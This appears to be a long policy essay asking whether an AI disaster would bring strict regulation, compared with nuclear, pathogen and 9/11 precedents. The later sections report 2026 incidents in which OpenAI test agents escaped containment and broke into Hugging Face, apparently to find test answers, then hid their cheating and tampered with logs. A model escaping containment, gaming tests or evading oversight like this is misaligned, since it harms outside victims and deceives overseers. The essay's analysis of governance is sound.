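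In a 1983 study, the Energy Information Administration examined why utilities had cancelled 100 reactors since 1972. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half the cancellations, and trouble raising money to 44. Utilities said that changing or uncertain regulation contributed to 37 but was not the only cause of any. They cited regulation about as often before the 1979 accident as after it. The agency warned that counting reasons is a crude way to measure their importance, and a company may prefer some explanations to others. Still, if the accident had suddenly made regulation the industry's main problem, utilities would probably have cited it more often afterwards.

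The accident may still have reduced reactor construction. The NRC issued more than a dozen construction permits a year in 1977 and 1978, then two in 1979 and none for the rest of the century. Until 1980, utilities cancelled only reactors they had not started to build. In the next three years, they abandoned 18 that were already under construction. Some of this would have happened anyway, since the plants still on order were older projects and further along. But an industry with few customers has trouble absorbing new costs, and the accident may well have prevented a recovery in the 1980s.

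Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, make the much stronger claim that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. They start from an official-sounding goal of 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. By 1975, utilities were already ordering far too few reactors to reach that goal, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened without the accident. Congress's auditors at the GAO gave a more believable account, in which falling demand, inflation and earlier safety rules hurt the industry first and the accident then hardened public opposition.

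### Regulation and the cost of a reactor

The best evidence for lc's argument is the cost of the plants that utilities did finish. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries and reports their overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. American reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

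Part of this gap comes from how the two groups were chosen. A reactor begun in the early 1970s could be finished by March 1979 if construction went smoothly, while a similar one with serious delays would fall into the later group. Costs had also been rising for years before the accident. Nordhaus describes an earlier jump in *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, which he wrote for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power. In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that reactor licensing had to comply fully with a new environmental law. Licensing stopped for about two years, and reactors finished under the resulting rules cost about 25% more and took over two years longer. Nordhaus uses this to show that regulation affects the cost and speed of construction, but it also shows that opponents could impose a good deal of regulation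 through the courts without an accident.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accused Lovering and colleagues of cherry-picking data and objected to their leaving out interest. The objection about interest may support lc's argument. A utility pays interest for as long as construction lasts, so overnight cost, which excludes interest, understates the damage from a long regulatory delay.

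Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, divided the cost of one common reactor type into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect expenses, such as engineering services and site supervision, made up 72% of the increase. Safety rules caused some of this, because engineers had to redo work when the requirements changed, but poor planning and low morale also contributed. The researchers also found that safety regulation explained only part of a later rise in the cost of containment buildings.

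Individual plants varied a great deal too. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* points out that St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction at the time of the accident, was still finished in six years at a fairly competitive price. The new rules made reactors more expensive, probably by a lot, but it was still possible to build an affordable one.

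The existing nuclear industry kept operating after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC gave full-power licences to 51 more reactors between 1980 and 1996, and American nuclear plants generated three times as much electricity in 2003 as in 1979. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island went back into service in 1985 and ran until 2019. lc expects the AI company responsible for a disaster to close all its research, but the nuclear case suggests that a government may be much harsher towards new projects than towards machines that are already running and earning money.

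### Chernobyl and the spread of blame

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 is a better test of whether a disaster can hurt an industry that is still growing. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) compared yearly growth in the number of operating reactors before and after the accident in 34 countries. Growth fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country per year, depending on whether they adjusted for national income or existing trends. In the 15 democracies it fell by 0.7 to 1.2. In the other countries the drop was at most about 0.3, and in one version of the calculation there was no drop.

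These estimates count everything that changed after 1986 as an effect of Chernobyl, including any change in demand or fuel prices that the controls miss. The number of operating reactors also lags behind decisions to build. American utilities placed their last orders in 1978, so even without Chernobyl the American fleet would have stopped growing once they had finished or abandoned the plants on order. It kept growing until 1990. Another version of the work, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies, which seems more plausible than an instant halt.

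Even so, Chernobyl suggests that an accident in one country can damage a technology's reputation in others. Many Western voters evidently took the accident as a warning about their own reactors, though they could have blamed it on Soviet engineering alone.

Makarin and colleagues think that fossil-fuel companies helped sustain fear of nuclear power. They found no sign that American legislators who received more money from these companies voted against nuclear power more often before Chernobyl. After the accident those legislators did, and the donations grew. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions also became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy. lc imagines politicians competing to condemn an unpopular company without being paid to. But nuclear power's opponents included an industry that stood to gain from its failure, and it isn't obvious who would have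 the same reason to oppose AI.

### Gain-of-function research, before and after the pandemic

The United States restricted gain-of-function research in 2014 after laboratory accidents that made nobody ill, though So8res treated the lack of a ban on this research as evidence that governments don't respond to warning shots. That summer, government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and a dangerous strain of bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. A group of scientists publicly called for limits on creating potential pandemic pathogens. In October, the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017, when officials replaced it with a special review of risky proposals.

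The response to COVID-19 was slower. In December 2022, two months after So8res wrote that campaigners had achieved approximately nothing, Congress barred the health department from funding certain pathogen research in countries of concern. The Biden administration published broader oversight rules in May 2024, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It ended federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended that support in the United States until officials wrote a stricter policy, due within 120 days.

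The timing fits lc's theory fairly well. By early 2023 the FBI and the Department of Energy were known to favour a laboratory origin for COVID-19, and the CIA joined them in January 2025, though with low confidence. In April 2025 the White House replaced a government website about the disease with a page that presented a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. The executive order came less than three weeks later. So once those in power blamed a laboratory, they acted against laboratories, including American ones that nobody had accused of starting the pandemic.

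The origin of the virus remains disputed. Other American intelligence agencies leaned towards natural transmission from animals, and in June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization said that most of the evidence pointed that way, though it could not rule out a leak. lc's argument depends less on the true origin than on what officials believe, but this means that blame can depend on who wins an election. A new administration with its own quarrels with China and with public-health scientists might have restricted the research anyway. The rules of 2022 and 2024 also came before the White House endorsed the leak theory.

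This record weakens So8res's claim that nothing could be done. It does much less to support the hope that governments will act in time, because the suspension came more than five years after the pandemic began. A suspension pending a new policy also falls short of curtailment, because it can end, as the 2014 pause did. As So8res had pointed out, this was a much easier target than AI.

### A forceful response aimed elsewhere

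The United States responded strongly to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Congress authorised military force within a week, and within seven weeks it passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers. In November it created the Transportation Security Administration to take over airport screening. The Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003 with staff from 22 existing agencies. Government spending on intelligence rose from $26.7 billion in 1998 to $80.1 billion in 2010, before adjusting for inflation.

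In March 2003 the United States also invaded Iraq. The official commission on the 11 September attacks later found no evidence that Iraq had worked with al-Qaeda to carry them out.

The response to 11 September did not punish an American industry. The hijackers had used American airliners, and security at American airports had failed to stop them. Yet eleven days after the attacks, President Bush signed a law that gave the airlines up to $5 billion in cash and $10 billion in loan guarantees, and limited their liability. The public had a foreign enemy to hate, and the government saw the airlines as victims and as essential to the country.

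If terrorists or a hostile government used an AI company's model to kill people, its executives could present the company as another victim. The precedent of 2001 suggests that the company might receive money as well as sympathy.

### Who is ready when it happens

Bucky's list of differences between pandemics and meltdowns, which lc accepted as a better explanation than the one in the post, fits the record fairly well. Bucky argued that voters notice public spending more than they notice lost growth. After COVID-19, Congress dropped about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's main spending bill, while restricting pathogen research cost the Treasury nothing. Bucky also noted that a country can prevent meltdowns at home on its own. The NRC could order changes at every American plant, but the US government could only withdraw its own money from a laboratory in China. Finally,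 Bucky suspected that the anti-nuclear lobby had been unusually strong. The movement was already winning in 1976, three years before the accident, when California passed a law that blocked new reactors until the government solved the problem of nuclear waste.

Political scientists call a sudden, harmful event that pushes an issue up the public agenda a focusing event. Thomas Birkland compared several kinds in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that the damage alone didn't determine what Congress did next. Engineers and seismologists who wanted better building standards used each new earthquake to argue for them. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and after a hurricane Congress talked mostly about relief. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, legislators had been arguing for more than a decade about who should pay for spills. They passed the Oil Pollution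 Act the following year.

The response to the 2001 attacks also drew on existing proposals. A national commission had recommended a homeland security agency months earlier, and officials had wanted some of the Patriot Act's powers for years. In 2014, scientists worried about gain-of-function research were already organised when the government's laboratories started having accidents. On this evidence, Elmore's advice to persuade people before a disaster looks sensible. The evidence also counts against lc's picture of improvised revenge, since legislators in a hurry tend to take up whatever proposal is most readily available, and after an AI disaster the AI companies would have proposals too.

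Bucky agreed with lc that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation and even international agreements. But Bucky worried that a small one wouldn't, and that small ones, caused by weaker systems, were more likely. Three Mile Island and the laboratory accidents of 2014 offer some reassurance, since they caused no confirmed deaths and still brought new restrictions. In both cases, though, the government already licensed or paid for the work it wanted to restrict, and people outside government had been asking for restrictions.

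## What followed when AI agents broke into other companies in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when several hundred of them broke into Hugging Face. Chris Painter, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later told senators that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and the agents got into five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to their test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three similar cases, and Meta revealed another on 6 August, according to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a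 Warning Shot?*, a newsletter essay from that month. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

None of the companies reported any deaths, so these incidents can't show what would follow a disaster on the scale lc had in mind. They do test lc's mechanism, because it was about as clear as it ever gets who was responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and it suspected a leading lab. Five days later, OpenAI admitted responsibility. lc's argument also depends on people getting angry, and here the anger came from politicians rather than the victim. Klonick notes that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked the OpenAI team and called the agents' autonomy "quite mind-blowing".

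### From July to December

The day after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a direct response to the hack. On 23 July, another bipartisan group proposed the FRONTIER Act, which *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes as a single national system of audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Legislators could hardly have drafted all that in two days, so the attack probably did more to draw attention to the FRONTIER Act than to bring it about.

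On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve all its data about the attack. A Pennsylvania statement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, accuses OpenAI of having "released" an experimental model. The model had escaped from an internal test, but lc never expected politicians to get the details right before they got angry.

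By September, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who had hoped in 2022 that warning shots would change the labs from the inside, was by then leading alignment science at Anthropic. He publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, used both statements when he opened an investigation on 10 September, as Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to hand over internal communications about the attack. That week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026).

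Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, likewise citing both the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers. They asked for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. There is no good way to separate the effect of the hack from that of people inside the labs saying they were frightened.

Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, told senators, "These are our warning shots." Hawley asked why AI developers shouldn't pay for whatever their systems break. Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged senators to consider strict liability for injuries, deaths and damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company would have to pay even if no one proved it had been careless.

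On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

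The accord followed the incidents, but they did not necessarily cause it. The administration had already taken a much harsher step in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public.

Two lawsuits resulted directly from the attack. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group is seeking an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, but no money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public. He wants a judge to order changes and take away any profits from the practices he objects to (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered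 changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking $2,500 per violation, and alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of losing control of agents after disclosing only 27 to the public.

Neither lawsuit restricts OpenAI unless it loses or settles. If California won, the court might order OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors its models, but OpenAI could probably comply and still do as much research as before.

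The European Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. It had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October and was still assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investigations could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August under the EU's AI Act, which predates the incidents. The act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers break-ins during testing.

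### The bills before Congress

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) expected none of the leading proposals to pass that year (*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Two stronger bills and a revised FRONTIER Act appeared at the start of December, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared all three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None of the bills below was in force in early December.

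| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Make large AI companies report safety incidents and build the means to shut down, slow or suspend their models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day | Klonick |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules | ABC News |
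| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Create a regulator that can block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards | Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Put government evaluators inside AI companies, set binding standards and make developers liable for unintended harm to others | Hashim and colleagues |

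The MONITOR Act is close to the FDA-style approval that lc put at the weak end of the range in 2022. Only two of the bills would clearly allow curtailment. Sanders's bill would impose it, and the SAFE AI Act would let a government testing office limit how fast a company's models improve or how much goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the office ban fully automated AI research. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of it would take 18 months to come into effect.

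In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. lc had expected lobbyists to write the laws after an AI disaster, and here Anthropic, whose own models had broken into other organisations, was trying to write one.

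### What carried on

The clearest restrictions OpenAI adopted because of the attack apply to its tests. Xinhua lists more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. These may well make another break-in less likely, but they don't require the company to do less research.

AI companies also kept releasing models. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in the autumn, complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack, and by mid-November the research group Epoch AI was testing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, against Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2. Spending rose too. The 2026 plans that Fortune reported in October for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta total as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. But companies commit to data centres well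 in advance, so spending would fall slowly even after a serious scare.

In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back. Such delays would matter more than anything Congress had done by then, but the companies could delay releases and still continue the research behind them.

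This also bears on *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, a play-money market created by the alignment researcher Leo Gao. The 18% estimate dates from December 2025. For the market to resolve yes, at least two of six named organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had to change course sharply. A public statement calling the event a warning shot could be part of the evidence if it came with a change in priorities. OpenAI came fairly close to that wording when a spokesperson called the attack "an important moment for AI safety" and a warning about more capable AI. But better-isolated tests at one company fall far short of the change the market requires.

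### Why people noticed this one

Digital Spirits argues that little about the July attack was new, and that officials had ignored a string of earlier warnings:

- In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records.
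- In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so.
- On 1 July, researchers described what may be the first ransomware attacker to run entirely on AI.

The essay suggests that the July attack got attention partly because the labs themselves said it mattered. The news about Mythos, by contrast, was deep inside a 244-page document, and lesser-known security firms publicised the Mexican thefts.

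This is probably part of the explanation, but lc's theory offers another. The Chinese and Mexican operations had human culprits, and Mythos had no obvious victim. The July case had a victim, and there was no criminal or foreign government to blame instead of the company that had made the agents. If people respond to culprits more than to dangers, the July case is the one that should have got a response, even though the Mexican thefts look considerably worse.

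Most of the blame stayed with OpenAI. Both lawsuits name only that company, although its spokesperson protested that every major lab had found the same problem. Digital Spirits points out that OpenAI's attack was more serious than Anthropic's three attacks, because OpenAI's agents had discovered a previously unknown software flaw. The difference in treatment may therefore be fair, but it still matches Oliver Habryka's worry in 2022 that people would punish one company and learn nothing general about AI. The bills are better evidence for lc's argument because they would apply across the industry.

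Klonick thinks the labs misdescribed the attack. OpenAI described its models as so capable and determined that they had fought their way out, but it had lowered their safeguards for the test and failed to contain them. In Klonick's view, this turned an apology into an advertisement shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. Klonick doesn't accuse OpenAI of staging the attack, but worries that legislators who believe the story will respond with a kill switch for an unstoppable machine, when the actual problem was a careless company with no outside supervision. Klonick would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how labs contain their models, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to others. A bad rule would also be hard to remove, as the law behind cookie notices on websites has been.

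The case for ordinary negligence is strong, but Painter's testimony suggests that negligence isn't the full explanation. He said that the agents spent days hiding their cheating and tried to interfere with the logs. Better security would have protected Hugging Face, but weak security doesn't explain why the agents behaved that way. Congress has also moved some way towards Klonick's list since July. The SAFE AI Act includes liability and would have the government test models before companies use them internally, the stage at which this attack happened.

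At the September hearing, the main argument against going further was competition with China. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, feared that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. Gallego has a point about agents that misbehave in public, but China could control those tightly and still race to build more capable models. That race would make American legislators reluctant to limit research.

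### lc's 2026 prediction

In 2022, lc thought a survivable AI disaster was unlikely. In a July 2026 comment, lc instead predicted so many warning shots that people would get tired of them. lc joked that someone would go to OpenAI's headquarters to beg for no more, and an employee would promise that the fifteenth attempt would be the charm, then blow up an orphanage.

lc could hold both views, since an orphanage is not ten million people. Still, the joke is about AI that is dangerous enough to kill and too weak to finish the job, and in 2022 lc had expected to see little of that. It also has OpenAI still in business after fourteen failures. That is hard to square with a public that wrecks the guilty company, unless none of the fourteen was big enough to make it angry.

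One reply agreed, saying that AI had always done strange and harmful things but had been too incompetent for anyone to take much notice. Another suggested that an incident counts as a warning shot only if it is scary compared with the last one. By that standard, a steady series of similar accidents would soon stop having any effect.

A third commenter thought lc's attitude might help make the prediction come true. This person wrote that a warning shot is a social construct, and that unless somebody has explained the risk of extinction, governments will respond to an attack like July's by regulating cybersecurity, not loss of control. In *the myth of ai warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore had said much the same about preparing the public. The commenter had been trying to interest French journalists, who were busy with a ban on social media for under-15s. In the US, however, members of Congress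 had by December written bills about superintelligence and the pace of AI research, which go well beyond cybersecurity.

A more hopeful reply proposed pausing now, while warning shots are plentiful and not yet deadly, because a pause would leave time for more warning shots and each would make the next pause easier to win. The plan assumes that people will keep being alarmed, which lc's comment denies.

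### Three Mile Island without the NRC

The lack of deaths can't fully explain the mild response. Three Mile Island had no identifiable victims either, and the NRC still suspended new operating licences. Going by that precedent, an accident with an obvious culprit might have been enough to prompt a stronger response, even if no one died.

Fear is one likely difference, because a reactor meltdown threatens the people who live nearby, whereas most people have never heard of Hugging Face and lost nothing in the attack. The NRC could also withhold licences, but no American agency licenses AI research. The three December proposals would first have to create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The European Commission is the closest equivalent to the NRC, but its law may not cover the tests in which the agents escaped. lc's argument is mostly about whether people would be angry enough, but in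 2026 many officials were angry and few could act quickly.

Bucky's worry that small AI accidents wouldn't bring strong regulation fits the record so far. But fewer than five months had passed by early December, and Congress didn't pass the Oil Pollution Act until the year after the Exxon Valdez spill. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, although Hashim and Irwin point out that they will still need some Republican votes. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act that month, most of it would not take effect until mid-2028.
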